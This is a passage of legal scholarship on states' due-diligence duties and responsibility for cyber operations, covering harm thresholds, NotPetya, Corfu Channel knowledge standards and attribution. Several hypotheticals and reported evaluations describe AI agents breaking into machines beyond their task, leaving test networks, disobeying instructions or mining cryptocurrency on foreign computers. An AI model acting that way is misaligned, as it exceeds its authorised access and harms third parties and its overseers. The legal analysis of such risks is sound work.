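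The Articles do not rule out this reading, because they are not themselves binding. Pemmaraju recalls that the General Assembly only "took note" of them, and as of 2015 the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them. But if custom goes further than the Articles, there should be evidence that states have accepted the wider rule, and there is little. The radio and broadcasting conventions bind only their parties, and states may have written them precisely because custom did not cover the matter. Kreuzer also cites Germany and the Netherlands as accepting that non-physical harm can count, but Germany was discussing violations of sovereignty, and the Netherlands was explaining a duty that it derives from *Corfu Channel*.

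Kreuzer also argues that the rule would lose most of its practical use in cyberspace if it covered only physical harm. That is a good reason for states to adopt a wider rule, but it doesn't show that they have.

The word "physical" also excludes the effects states constantly have on each other through interest rates, taxes and subsidies. The ILC did not want a duty that covered "virtually any activity". Anyone who removes the word needs another way to exclude these effects. Kreuzer proposes several criteria for economic harm, such as the amount lost and the number of people affected, but concedes that states have not endorsed any of them enough to make it law.

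The limit to physical harm is therefore probably not part of customary international law, but states have only begun to settle which non-physical harms count. Loss of function is the most likely to qualify, because it is closest to what the ILC wanted to measure. A hospital, for example, can count the hours its systems were down and the operations it cancelled.

### The Tallinn Manual's higher threshold

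The Tallinn Manual's experts agreed that an operation need not cause physical damage or injury, as CCDCOE's *Transboundary harm* records. But Rule 6 still requires both an effect on another state's rights and "serious adverse consequences". The four main versions of the test compare like this:

| Test | How grave must the harm be? | Must it involve another state's rights? | Must it have physical effects? |
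|---|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel rule | No separate minimum | Yes | No |
| 2001 Articles | Significant | No | Yes |
| No-harm rule as Coco and de Souza Dias and Costa Rica read it | Significant | No | No |
| Tallinn Manual, Rule 6 | Serious | Yes | No |

The ILC deliberately placed "significant" below "serious", so the manual's wording looks like a stricter test. Kreuzer notes that the manual doesn't explain the choice, and suspects that the experts took the phrase from *Trail Smelter*, where the arbitrators wrote of "serious consequence". Finland has since used "significant", while Canada and Ecuador are among the governments that follow the manual's wording. Kreuzer concludes that lawyers can't yet draw a meaningful line between the two terms. This is plausible for large incidents, but the choice of term could decide whether a moderate one meets the threshold. If malware disables a clinic's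 booking system for two days, for example, the harm is more than detectable but hardly serious.

The Corfu Channel rule excludes small incidents for a different reason. Coco and de Souza Dias give the example of hackers who briefly deface an unimportant government website. They think the state of origin is not responsible for failing to stop this, because the defacement may not infringe any right of the targeted state.

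Kreuzer treats a violation of rights as evidence that harm is serious. Harm is usually significant if the operation would have broken international law had a state carried it out. Other harm may still be significant once it has become what Schmitt calls a "concern in inter-state relations". Government protests are the best evidence of such concern. The test is flexible but somewhat circular, since harm becomes significant when governments treat it as significant. It also favours states whose protests get attention.

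### Six kinds of harm

Physical damage and injury have the strongest support, because all four tests can cover them. The difficulty is usually proving causation. In September 2020 a cyber operation disrupted a German hospital, and a woman who had to go to another hospital died. Kreuzer notes that it is not clear whether faster treatment would have saved her. An injured state would have to show that the operation caused her death.

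There is nearly as much support for treating loss of function as serious enough when the system is critical infrastructure. In December 2015, for example, a cyberattack cut power to hundreds of thousands of Ukrainian homes for six hours. The UN expert reports of 2015 and 2021 describe attacks on critical infrastructure as especially harmful. Germany thinks substantial software failures alone may violate a state's sovereignty.

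States disagree about which infrastructure is critical. Kreuzer finds that nearly all definitions include health care, finance, government, food, transport, communications, energy and water. Uruguay adds any service that affects more than 30 percent of its population, and Russia's definition could cover almost any state agency. The 2021 UN report leaves the choice to each state. A court would have to look at what actually stopped working, because if a state's designation settled the legal question, that state could expand its neighbours' duties by lengthening its list.

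There is less support for treating deleted or altered data as serious harm when nothing else goes wrong. Coco and de Souza Dias include data loss and corruption among the harms that the no-harm rule can cover. They also report the view that merely corrupting data may not infringe a state's sovereignty or its right to be free from intervention, in which case the Corfu Channel rule would not apply. The seriousness of the harm depends largely on what the data were for. A company that restores a deleted archive from a backup the same afternoon has suffered very little, but altering blood types in a hospital database could cause grave harm even if every computer still works.

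Governments increasingly object to economic loss, but they haven't agreed how much loss counts as serious harm. In 2021 President Biden said the United States expected Russia to act whenever a ransomware operation came from its territory. Kreuzer considers this an outlier, because most official criteria depend on scale. The criteria in the EU's 2019 sanctions rules, for instance, include the amount of money lost, the number of people affected and the disruption to economic activity. An attack that meets these criteria allows the EU to impose sanctions, but it doesn't necessarily breach international law.

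Cyber harm is also hard to measure. One 2020 estimate put the annual cost of cybercrime at about $1 trillion, and another from the same year forecast $10.5 trillion by 2025. Figures this far apart are a poor basis for a test that relies on objective measurement, although a single company's losses are easier to check.

For elections, it matters whether an operation changes the count or tries to change voters' minds. Coco and de Souza Dias argue that coercive interference with a ballot-counting system violates the ban on intervention, so a state that knowingly lets hackers do this from its territory may breach the Corfu Channel rule. Support for a duty covering disinformation is much weaker. Several scholars apply the no-harm rule to disinformation, as does Costa Rica when it harms individuals, but Kreuzer doubts that lawyers can develop clear enough criteria for harmful content. Iran has argued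 that states must control technology companies whose conduct abroad violates other states' "public order". A duty in those terms could require governments to suppress speech that is lawful at home.

Espionage has the weakest support as a harm that triggers the duty. States spy on each other constantly and prosecute captured spies, but they don't formally object to every operation. Scholars disagree about whether spying is lawful, unlawful or neither. Coco and de Souza Dias think some cyber espionage affects other states' rights without violating them, which would put it outside the Corfu Channel rule.

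The best candidate for an exception is the theft of trade secrets. The United States and China agreed in 2015 not to conduct or knowingly support it for commercial advantage, and in 2020 Britain and the United States protested against the hacking of vaccine research. Kreuzer infers from those protests that an operation against a single target can sometimes be serious enough, but doubts that every theft of intellectual property is significant. So if an AI agent breaks into a foreign server, copies some files and leaves everything running, the injured state will have trouble meeting any of the thresholds.

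### NotPetya

The NotPetya malware is a good test of these thresholds because it did enormous harm while leaving most of the hardware intact. In June 2017 hackers took over the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and used it to install the malware on customers' computers. NotPetya then spread without human direction, using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows. It scrambled the contents of the machines it reached and displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It reached ports, factories and headquarters on other continents through the internal networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. In February 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Russia's responsibility for an operation of its own would be a separate question from how much harm triggers a duty of care.

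The most widely quoted estimate of the total loss, more than $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment. The former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed the figure to the journalist Andy Greenberg for a 2018 article in *Wired*. Figures for individual victims are firmer but cover only part of the total. The shipping company Maersk estimated its loss at up to $300 million. Greenberg put the loss of the drug maker Merck at $870 million, but Merck later claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers. In 2020 American prosecutors attributed nearly $1 billion in losses to three victims.

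The 2001 Articles cover harm caused through physical consequences, so on a strict reading most of this harm might not count. Maersk reinstalled thousands of servers and tens of thousands of computers at great expense, but the malware had damaged their data and software, not their hardware. An injured state could reply that there were physical consequences, since ships waited outside ports and drug production stopped. It would still face the objection that the Articles concern lawful but hazardous activities, which hardly include releasing destructive malware. The Articles would fit better if a similar program had escaped from a security laboratory that was running it lawfully.

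If the no-harm rule is not limited to physical harm, it easily covers NotPetya. One company lost several hundred million dollars, which is well above "detectable", and the disruption lasted for weeks in some places. Kreuzer records that the EU referred to inaccessible data and "significant economic loss" when it imposed sanctions over the attack in 2020.

NotPetya would also meet the Tallinn Manual's requirement of serious consequences. The harder question under both the manual and the Corfu Channel rule is whether the malware infringed the rights of each state it reached. Coco and de Souza Dias argue that if sovereignty is a separate binding rule, a state may breach it by causing functional harm in government networks abroad. That describes what happened to Ukrainian ministries quite well and what happened to a private shipping company less well, although the manual's experts would ask only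 whether the same act would have been unlawful if the state of origin had done it. A government that denies that sovereignty is a separate rule could accept every loss estimate and still deny that the Corfu Channel rule applied.

The $10 billion figure for NotPetya would also be of limited use in a claim, because it combines losses in many countries and each injured state would normally have to show harm to itself. This would not matter for the states that lost the most, but a country where NotPetya disabled two small firms might fall below every threshold.

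### Adding small harms together

*Trail Smelter* suggests that a state can count harm that builds up over time. The arbitrators assessed the damage to trees from 1932 to 1937 as a whole, although it varied by year and species. Kreuzer applies this reasoning to ransomware, where a long series of attacks from the same country may be significant even if one attack on one business might not be. Australia and the United States have both warned about the cumulative effect of low-level cyber operations, although neither was stating a rule of law.

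The analogy works best when the small harms have a common source. All the fumes came from one smelter, just as all the damage from a self-spreading worm comes from one release. If the worm costs 2,000 foreign companies $50,000 each, no single loss would interest a foreign ministry, but the total is $100 million. The same reasoning should apply when an operator runs thousands of copies of an AI agent, since the copies are parts of one activity.

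It is harder to justify adding up the harm caused by forty unrelated criminal groups just because they operate from the same country. The argument for doing so is that the duty concerns the government's own conduct, and a single failure, such as having no usable law against cybercrime, may have helped all forty. The objection is that any large country with many computers would then cross the threshold through volume alone, even if its police were competent. A sensible compromise would be to add the harms together only where the same failure by the state contributed to them, but no court has adopted this test.

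Adding up losses is less useful under the Corfu Channel rule. If no single attack infringes a right of another state, a thousand such attacks together do not obviously infringe one either. The injured state would have to show that the campaign as a whole did something the individual attacks did not, such as preventing its government from collecting taxes.

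## What must a state know before it has to act?

A government is not obliged to act against harm it had no way of knowing about, even if the harm is very serious. Lawyers distinguish three levels of knowledge. A government has *actual knowledge* if its police have found a server and seen that it is attacking a foreign hospital. It has *constructive knowledge* if it should have known about the attack, for instance because three detailed complaints lay unopened in a ministry's inbox. It is *aware of a risk* if no harm has occurred yet, but it knows that a laboratory keeps a self-spreading program on a server connected to the internet.

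The no-harm rule requires the least knowledge. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024), a chapter on AI, argues that the mere existence of a risk may trigger it. In the Corfu Channel rule, the word "knowingly" clearly covers actual knowledge. Coco and Dias think it also covers constructive knowledge, but governments disagree about this.

### How the Court inferred Albania's knowledge

*The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), decided by the International Court of Justice, is still the best guide to what counts as knowledge. Britain could not prove who had mined the strait, so it argued that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The Court held that a state's control over its territory and waters does not by itself mean that the state "necessarily" knew, or ought to have known, of every unlawful act there. Nor does control alone shift the burden of proof.

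But a state that controls its territory also controls most of the evidence, so the victim state can rarely obtain direct proof. The Court therefore allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", as long as these left no reasonable doubt. It added that other states may ask the territorial state for an explanation, and that merely claiming ignorance is not an adequate answer.

Some of the evidence concerned Albania's behaviour. Its forces had watched the channel closely since at least May 1946, when a coastal battery fired towards two British cruisers. Captain Ali Shtino, who stood in for the coastal commander just before the explosions, testified that lookout posts had to report every movement to him. When British minesweepers uncovered the minefield in November, Albania protested to the United Nations about the ships but not about the mines. Greece immediately appointed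 a commission of inquiry, and Albania did not. The Court thought this conduct would make sense if Albania knew about the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

The rest of the evidence concerned what a lookout could have seen or heard. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area. In January 1949 the experts ran a test on the coast on a moonless night. From a monastery where Albania kept a lookout post, they could hear a blacked-out motor ship 1,800 metres away and see it up to about 1,900 metres away. They concluded that lookouts keeping a normal watch must have noticed the minelaying, and the Court found that the Albanian government had known of it.

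The Court also considered when Albania knew, because this determined what it could still have done. If the mines had been laid only the night before the explosions, Albania might not have had time to notify shipping in general. But a lookout reported the British warships at about 13:00, almost two hours before the first mine exploded at about 14:53, and Albania did nothing to warn them in that time.

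*Individual Opinion by Judge Alvarez* (1949) agreed with the judgment but went further than the majority, treating every state as knowing, or having a duty to know, of harmful acts wherever it has local authorities. A state that pleaded ignorance would have to prove it. Applied to computer networks, this rule would make a government prove that it did not know about each misused server in any area where it has local authorities. The majority's refusal to shift the burden of proof protects governments from having to do this.

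### Is it enough that a state should have known?

*Corfu Channel* is weaker authority for constructive knowledge than lawyers often suggest. *Cyberspace, Non-State Actors and the Obligation to Prevent Transboundary Harm* (Buchan, 2016) and *Securing Cyber Space* (Couzigou) both quote the passage about a state that answers a request for an explanation by pleading ignorance, but that passage concerns what a state must tell others after the event. The Court used circumstantial evidence to find that Albania actually knew. It did not apply a "should have known" standard, though the judgment does not rule one out.

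The ICJ's 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide also supports taking into account what a state should have known. As Couzigou and Buchan both note, the Court thought it enough that a state "was aware, or should normally have been aware" of a serious danger of genocide. However, the Court was interpreting a treaty on genocide, so its caution against generalising from that judgment applies here too.

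Governments were divided when UNIDIR compared their positions in 2021. Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania and Switzerland accepted constructive knowledge. Norway, for example, said that a state may breach the duty if it "objectively should have known" about an operation and fails to address it. New Zealand wanted to require actual knowledge. Buchan writes that the first *Tallinn Manual*'s experts could not agree either.

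UNIDIR gives three arguments against the wider standard: states agree that no state has to monitor everything, the relevant court cases arose in very particular settings, and the victim will normally notify the other state, giving it actual knowledge. The argument about notice is weak where a program does its damage before the victim can trace it, and UNIDIR itself questions whether victims can always identify the origin of an operation.

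If only actual knowledge counted, a government could escape the duty by not looking. In Corfu Channel, Albania's own vigilance helped to prove the case against it, so requiring actual knowledge would encourage other governments to watch less closely. That seems a good enough reason to accept constructive knowledge as well, provided that "should have known" refers to what a reasonable government would have found out at the time.

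### Hijacked servers and passing traffic

Suppose criminals take over a rented server in a commercial data centre and use it to disable a clinic abroad. The state has no lookout post from which to see that server, which is one of thousands, and the company that owns it may not have noticed the takeover. Even if the company has noticed, its knowledge is not automatically the government's. On the Court's reasoning, the server's location alone does not prove that the state knew or should have known about the attack.

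Other facts might. Couzigou would presume knowledge in four situations:

- the state guards its networks intensively
- the malware or weakness affecting its networks has been widely reported
- the operation is of a kind that network operators nearly always detect, such as a flood of traffic far above normal levels
- attackers have already used the same infrastructure for a series of similar operations

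Buchan adds the case of a country that has become a well-known sanctuary for hackers.

Repeated attacks are better evidence of a state's knowledge than intensive guarding, even though guarding seems closest to the facts of *Corfu Channel*. Albania was watching the exact stretch of water where the mines lay, whereas a government may guard its military networks closely and pay little attention to commercial hosting. If servers at the same hosting company attacked foreign clinics in January, February and March, and the police knew about all three attacks, the government had good reason to expect another in April.

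Buchan would also consider a state's technical capacity and the speed of the operation. A state with few specialists may reasonably miss a sophisticated intrusion that a richer state would detect. But neither state has to know who is behind the attack, as in *Corfu Channel*. Couzigou points out that tracing a computer is much easier than tracing the person using it.

It is harder to establish that a state knew about an operation that only passed through its territory. Buchan and Couzigou extend the duty to transit states by analogy with the ICJ's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, which considered the passage of weapons through Nicaragua to insurgents in El Salvador. The analogy helps show that a state can owe a duty over things in transit. It helps less in deciding what the state should notice, because border guards can search a lorry full of rifles, but malicious data may cross a country in a fraction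 of a second among millions of harmless messages.

UNIDIR gives the example of the 2007 attack on Estonia, in which infected computers in 178 countries overwhelmed Estonian systems with traffic. Many of those countries could not have distinguished their share of the traffic from ordinary website visits, and blocking one source would have made little difference.

A transit state will usually learn of an operation from a notice or from a pattern of attacks. Couzigou argues that repeated or continuous attacks through a country's networks can be evidence that it knew or should have known of them. The kind of transit also matters, because an attacker who keeps a relay server in a country for six weeks leaves the police something to find, unlike one whose data merely crosses the country on a cable.

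### Monitoring and notice

When the United Nations experts explained norm 13(c) in 2021, they mentioned states that are aware of an operation or notified of it in good faith, but not states that should have known of it. They also wrote that states are not expected to monitor all activity on the networks in their territory.

Buchan thinks that constructive knowledge implies a duty to monitor, because a court can blame a government for failing to discover something only if the government should have been looking. He cites a contrary view from Schmitt, who in 2015 saw an emerging consensus against any such duty.

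Couzigou takes a middle position. Environmental law can require a government to monitor a chemical plant because the government knows which plants are dangerous. But any computer could become the source of serious harm, and monitoring them all would be practically impossible and would violate privacy and freedom of expression. Couzigou argues that a government should still make "reasonable efforts", a phrase from a 2010 Council of Europe report, to learn about cross-border disruptions. Couzigou expects more of states with advanced technology and of highly connected states, whose networks attackers are more likely to use.

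This fits the UN text well, because the experts ruled out a duty to monitor *all* activity but left room for a duty to pay some attention. That duty is fairly modest. A government should have an office that reads incoming warnings, follows public reports of malware on domestic networks and notices when similar incidents recur, none of which requires reading private communications.

Couzigou's contrast between computers and a chemical plant is also weaker for AI agents than for computers in general. A government cannot list every laptop that might someday be used to attack a hospital, but it may well know which of its own agencies test agents on hacking tasks. Those tests are identifiable and their hazard is known, so the reasons for not monitoring every private computer hardly apply to them.

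The UN experts did not specify what a notice must contain. Their closest guidance concerns a different norm, on requests for help with attacks on critical infrastructure. For those requests, they suggested common templates so that the requesting state provides "as complete and accurate information as possible", and noted that it helps to know whom to contact.

A useful notice would at least identify the machines involved and describe what they did, when they did it and the harm that resulted. It need not name the culprit. A message saying only that "attacks are coming from your country" gives the police almost nothing to investigate, although a careful government would ask for details before dismissing it. If the attacker is an agent that can move between rented machines, the notice should also describe its behaviour, because a list of addresses may be out of date within an hour.

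The notified state should acknowledge receipt and make every reasonable effort to help establish whether a wrongful act took place. The experts added that acknowledging a notice does not mean agreeing with it, and that receiving one does not make a state responsible for the act. A notice can be mistaken or dishonest, and without these assurances a government might reasonably fear that answering would look like a confession.

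### Must a state foresee the particular act?

Albania had almost two hours to warn the British ships, but an autonomous system may do all its damage in seconds, before anyone in government hears of it. In such cases, a state could have acted in time only on what it knew beforehand, when nobody could yet say exactly what the system would do.

Under the no-harm rule, a risk of harm is enough to require a state to act, although far-fetched malfunctions fall outside the rule. Coco and Dias quote the International Law Commission's view that a state must "keep abreast of technological changes and scientific developments". A government therefore has to follow later research on activities it has already approved.

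Coco and Dias go further by applying similar reasoning to the Corfu Channel rule. They argue that because AI systems are well documented to be at risk of failing in situations they were not trained for, a state can have constructive knowledge of any harm that results from using a system in such a situation. In their example, a state allows companies to use facial recognition on ethnic groups in another country, although the software was not trained to recognise members of those groups. The state should have known that this could undermine the other country's rights, even if it could not have predicted which people the software would misidentify.

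The example is persuasive because the gap in the training is specific and someone could have checked for it. The general argument is less persuasive. Coco and Dias wrote the chapter in July 2021, when most AI systems performed one narrow task. A general-purpose agent constantly meets situations that differ in some way from its training, so under their test the state would have constructive knowledge of almost anything the agent did. A more workable test would be whether the operator used the agent under conditions in which nobody had tested it.

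A government could also reply that this argument treats hindsight as knowledge. After an accident, anyone can call it an instance of a known problem, such as "AI systems sometimes fail". If a description that general were enough, every state that hosts AI systems would always have known, and the word "knowingly" would no longer limit the duty. That would be hard to reconcile with the Court's refusal to presume Albania's knowledge from its control of the coast. It would also erase Coco and Dias's own distinction between a rule that requires knowledge of an act and one that requires only a risk.

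What a state must know depends partly on when its knowledge is assessed. Marques, a doctoral researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued in March 2026 that lawyers should ask what was reasonably foreseeable when the state deployed the system. If a state deploys an AI cyber capability without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision, Marques would treat harm from its predictable behaviour as foreseeable. Marques would also treat harm as foreseeable if it was caused by someone exploiting a well-documented weakness, for example by feeding the system corrupted data. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the link between the state's conduct and the harm. Marques is writing about states' own operations, not due diligence, but the same question of timing applies to both.

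The Bosnian genocide judgment helps settle how specific a state's knowledge must be. The ICJ said that the duty to act arises when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of "a serious risk" of genocide. The state does not have to know which village the killers will attack. By analogy, a government would not have to foresee that an agent would guess a particular password on a particular company's server. It would be enough to know that agents of this type, with this kind of task and internet access, sometimes break into machines that are not part of the task.

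That level of detail seems about right, because a government can act on it. A government that knows an agent may leave its test network can check whether the network has a way out, but it could not work out which precaution to take from knowing only that software can fail. Under the Corfu Channel rule, though, knowledge of this kind may show only that the state should have looked more closely. The injured state would still have to show that a closer look would have revealed an act contrary to its rights, or at least a serious risk of one.

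### How published evaluations change what a state should know

What a government should know about a type of system depends largely on what others have already found out. Buchan argues that a state cannot deny knowledge of widely known facts, including those that the media or official channels have reported. Couzigou similarly treats wide reporting of malware as a reason to presume that a state knows about it. Their reasoning extends naturally to published evaluations, in which researchers test what a model does under set conditions, and to incident reports, although neither was writing about AI agents.

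Suppose a laboratory reports in March that a certain agent sometimes searches the internet for other machines to attack when it cannot complete a hacking exercise. A government agency that runs the same agent on a similar exercise in June, with an open internet connection, can no longer argue that nobody expected this behavior, as it could have in February. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents attacked outside systems, likewise changed what governments could later call unforeseeable.

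A government has little reason to act on an obscure paper about a different model, tested under conditions that no operator would use. It has more reason to act on a detailed report from a major laboratory about a model that public agencies already use, especially if the laboratory sent it the report directly. In that case, the government arguably has actual knowledge of the risk, even if the officials who received the report never passed it on. The Court in *Corfu Channel* inferred the Albanian government's knowledge from what lookouts on the coast must have seen, without asking who had told the ministers. A finding by a government's own research institute should likewise count as the government's knowledge.

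A reassuring evaluation can help a state, but only within the limits of the test. If an agent never attacked anything outside its task in a thousand runs on an isolated network, that is little evidence of what it will do with a live internet connection. A government that relied on that result when running another test on an isolated network would have a good argument that it could not have foreseen the harm. If it had connected the agent to the internet, it would have to explain why it thought the result still applied.

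A government that commissions evaluations will know about more dangers and so may have to act on more of them, which gives it a reason to avoid testing. The ILC's requirement to keep up with technology reduces this incentive, at least under the no-harm rule. A government that declined to test its agents, or didn't read the published results, could still face the argument that it should have known about the dangers.

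## Does the duty cover a state's own systems?

The duty of due diligence covers a state's own systems, although lawyers usually discuss it in connection with criminals and private companies. If a state's own agency runs the system that causes harm, the injured state often has a more direct claim, because it can treat the operation as an act of the state itself. Under some rules, the injured state then doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. For a state's own systems, due diligence matters most when an operation breaks none of those rules.

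Suppose an AI agent disables the computers of a foreign port. If criminals ran the agent, the port's government must show that the state of origin breached its duty of due diligence. If a navy ran it, the port's government must instead show that the navy's conduct counts as the state's own and that disabling the port broke a rule of international law.

### Whose conduct counts as the state's?

The ILC's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility set out the rules of attribution, which determine when the conduct of a person or body counts as the conduct of a state. The Articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts widely accept most of them as customary law.

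Article 4 covers state organs. An army unit, a police force, a tax office or a government research institute is an organ if it is part of the state under that state's own law, whatever its rank or function. In the attribution chapter of the book edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, Samuli Haataja adds that a body outside the formal structure also counts as an organ if it depends completely on the state.

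A contractor may fall under Article 5, which covers private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company that runs a prison. The *Tallinn Manual* gives the example of a company that the law authorises to conduct an offensive cyber operation against another state. Government money alone is not enough, so a firm that only sells laptops to a ministry falls outside Article 5.

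A company without governmental authority can also act for the state. Under Article 8, its conduct is the state's if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The ICJ has set a high standard for control. In *Nicaragua* (1986), it held that violations by Nicaraguan rebels were not American acts, even though the United States gave the rebels money, training and intelligence, because it lacked "effective control" of the operations in question. The Tallinn experts similarly considered that a state has effective control if it directs a software company in planting malicious code in an update, but not if it gives malware to hackers who decide for themselves how to use it.

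Instructions are often easier to prove than control, because a contract may record them. Lawyers disagree about how specific the instructions must be. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the ICJ referred to instructions for each operation in which violations occurred. James Crawford, the ILC's last special rapporteur on state responsibility, thought a state that gives open-ended instructions may be responsible for anything incidental to the task. His view matters for AI agents, because their operators tend to set a goal and let the agent choose the method.

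An independent company does not act for the state, with one main exception. Under Article 11, a state answers for private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own, as Iran did after militants seized the US embassy. Praising the conduct is not enough. As an example of adoption, Haataja cites the Tallinn experts' case of a state that uses its own cyber forces to shield private hackers so that they can continue. Without adoption, the injured state has to rely on due diligence, which may include a duty to regulate private developers under national law.

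### Does autonomy break the link?

Schmitt argues that autonomy can complicate the facts of attribution but not the law. An agent might rent servers in several countries and change its methods, so investigators could struggle to find out who launched it. But once they show that an army unit launched it, the operation is attributed to the state. What the unit expected or could have expected matters only for deciding whether the state broke a rule.

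Boutin (2022) finds the question harder in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*. A state can act only through human beings, and the Articles on State Responsibility do not provide for any other kind of conduct. Boutin infers that some human act or omission must have helped to cause the breach, though not necessarily the operator's. The operator of a defensive system that fires automatically may have only seconds to cancel and little idea of what is happening. Even a system that only makes recommendations may make them faster than anyone can check.

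Boutin's solution is to look at the more senior officials who chose the system, decided to deploy it and set its limits. They had time to ask whether it was reliable, and their decisions are also the state's conduct. Boutin therefore finds no "responsibility gap" for states, even where no individual operator had real control.

These two accounts nearly always lead to the same result, since Schmitt also relies on the human decision to use the system. The case is harder when no official made that decision. Suppose criminals steal an agent from an army laboratory and release it abroad, much as NotPetya's makers used an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency. The army built the agent but never launched it, so the attack is the criminals' operation. But the army's failure to secure its laboratory is still the state's conduct, and a duty of care determines whether that failure was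 wrongful.

Haataja describes autonomy as control that people exercise in advance. One of his examples is Mayhem, the program that won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The programs had to repair flaws in their own software and exploit flaws in their rivals' software without human help. Mayhem's decisions about which flaws to repair often surprised its developers. Haataja thinks they were still linked to the program because they had chosen its goal and given it its techniques. He also thinks a state could not escape responsibility by making a program a legal person under its domestic law, since attribution would still depend on the program's actual relationship with the state.

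### When a system exceeds its instructions

Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs, and of private bodies with governmental authority, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In the leading case, *Caire* (1929), Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, Jean-Baptiste Caire, then took him to their barracks and later killed him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had used their uniforms and barracks, and so appeared to be acting for the state. It would not have been responsible if the crime had been purely private.

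Article 7 covers organs, persons and entities. Under current law an AI agent is none of these, so an agent that leaves its test network is not the equivalent of a disobedient officer. Haataja therefore asks whether the official who used the software was acting in an official capacity. If so, the act is attributable to the state even if the result was unexpected. If an official secretly redirects a state's malware against a competitor of the official's family business, the act may be private, although the use of government servers would make it look official.

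Haataja also argues that software cannot disobey, because it can only do what its programming allows. That is true of a worm but misleading for an AI agent, which usually receives instructions in ordinary language and can fail to follow them. An agent told to leave outside machines alone may attack one anyway. The state is still responsible for the attack, because its officials chose to run the agent and accepted the risk that it would not follow its instructions.

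Boutin considers whether Articles 7 and 8 could apply directly to a much more autonomous AI, as if it were an agent of the state. This would solve the problem of attribution, but Boutin dislikes the implication that machines have legal or moral standing of their own. Present systems don't require this step. Article 7 is more useful for the people who work with the system. If a technician connects an AI agent to the internet against orders, for example, the connection is still the state's act.

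Article 7 does not extend to companies that fall only under Article 8. A state is responsible for their unauthorised acts if those acts were incidental to the mission, but not if they clearly went beyond it. The Tallinn experts would hold the state responsible if a company's malware spread from the intended target to a third country, but not if the company used the malware against a target it chose itself. Haataja reasons that a program's unforeseen acts are incidental if the program is still pursuing its assigned goal.

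This works well for an agent that breaks into an extra server to finish its task. It is less clear what should happen if the agent abandons the task and uses foreign computers to mine cryptocurrency. Neither the state nor the company wanted this, and it doesn't serve the mission. A court might still treat the mining as a risk of the operation the state ordered, which seems fairer to the victim than treating it as nobody's act.

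### Which rules can a state break by accident?

Attribution establishes only whose act it was. Under the ILC's approach, whether a breach requires intent, carelessness or neither depends on the rule of international law at issue, so the same accident can break one rule and not another.

In Schmitt's view, a state can violate another state's sovereignty by accident. One way is by causing physical damage on its territory, unless the damage is trivial. On the prevailing view, causing a permanent loss of function there also qualifies, but governments have not agreed about temporary failures. Schmitt gives the example of a state that sends a program to map a foreign network. Even if the spying is lawful, the state may violate sovereignty if the program unexpectedly damages the network.

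A state can also violate another state's sovereignty by interfering with functions that belong only to governments, such as collecting taxes or holding elections. The injured state does not have to show damage in these cases.

The British government denies that such a rule exists. In 2018 its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, accepted sovereignty as a general principle but found no specific rule against cyber operations that fall short of prohibited intervention. By 2020, according to Schmitt, no other state had publicly taken this position, although the US Defense Department's top lawyer had shown some sympathy for it. France, the Netherlands, Austria, Switzerland and the Czech Republic had taken the opposite view. Britain entered a reservation when NATO's 2020 doctrine treated sovereignty as a rule.

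Schmitt considers the majority view better founded in treaties and practice. The dispute matters greatly for accidents, because the prohibition on violating sovereignty is the one a malfunctioning program is most likely to breach. Without that prohibition, the injured state may have to rely on the no-harm rule.

The ban on intervention is much harder to break by accident. It forbids a state to coerce another in matters that international law leaves each state to decide, such as its choice of government. Schmitt argues that coercion implies intent. If an agent steals vaccine research and the laboratory has to shut down to check its data, the theft delays the country's response to a pandemic, but it is not an attempt to force a decision on the government. A state whose agent accidentally disables another state's vote-counting machines has probably not intervened in the election either, though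 it may have violated sovereignty by interfering with a governmental function.

The UN Charter also prohibits the use of force, and a cyber operation can break this rule if its effects are serious enough. Haataja notes that most lawyers would consider Stuxnet a use of force because it physically damaged centrifuges. The Charter does not specify how much care a state must take to avoid using force by mistake, an issue that arises mainly when a state thinks it is defending itself.

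### Does an honest mistake excuse the state?

Schmitt imagines a state whose cyber countermeasure against one country spreads to a second and permanently disables computers there. If the state should have known this would happen, it has violated the second country's sovereignty. Schmitt thinks this should count as a violation even if the state reasonably believed the countermeasure would not spread. Otherwise the victim would have no right to reparation, because that right depends on a wrongful act. He adds that the less control a state keeps over an operation, the fairer it is to make the state bear the risk.

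The ILC took a similar view of countermeasures, saying that a state that takes them "acts at its peril". If it blames the wrong government, it may itself be responsible for an unlawful act. Most of the Tallinn experts agreed, partly because they did not want countermeasures to multiply. A minority would have excused an honest and reasonable mistake.

Automatic retaliation is especially risky. Haataja (2024) observes in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* that a state usually knows the expected effects of an offensive operation beforehand and can design the software to suit. A program that hacks back by itself would have to make complex factual and legal judgments during the attack, including who is responsible and how strong a response is lawful. If the program is wrong, the state that deployed it bears the consequences.

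Mistaken self-defence may be different. The Tallinn experts would excuse a reasonable mistake about the need to use force, since waiting for certainty could be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for an attacking aircraft. The United States suggested that a state need not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and several other governments seemed to agree. But in *Oil Platforms* (2003), a dispute between Iran and the United States, the ICJ treated the necessity of self-defence as an objective question, which leaves little room to excuse mistakes.

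Scholars have recently begun to apply this debate to AI. Suppose an armed underwater drone mistakes two passing warships for attackers and sinks them. On a strict reading of the Charter, the state that deployed the drone has used force unlawfully, however careful it was. Some scholars tentatively favour asking whether the state acted reasonably and in good faith. Because no human held a belief about the warships when the drone fired, applying that test means asking whether officials trained, tested and deployed the drone responsibly.

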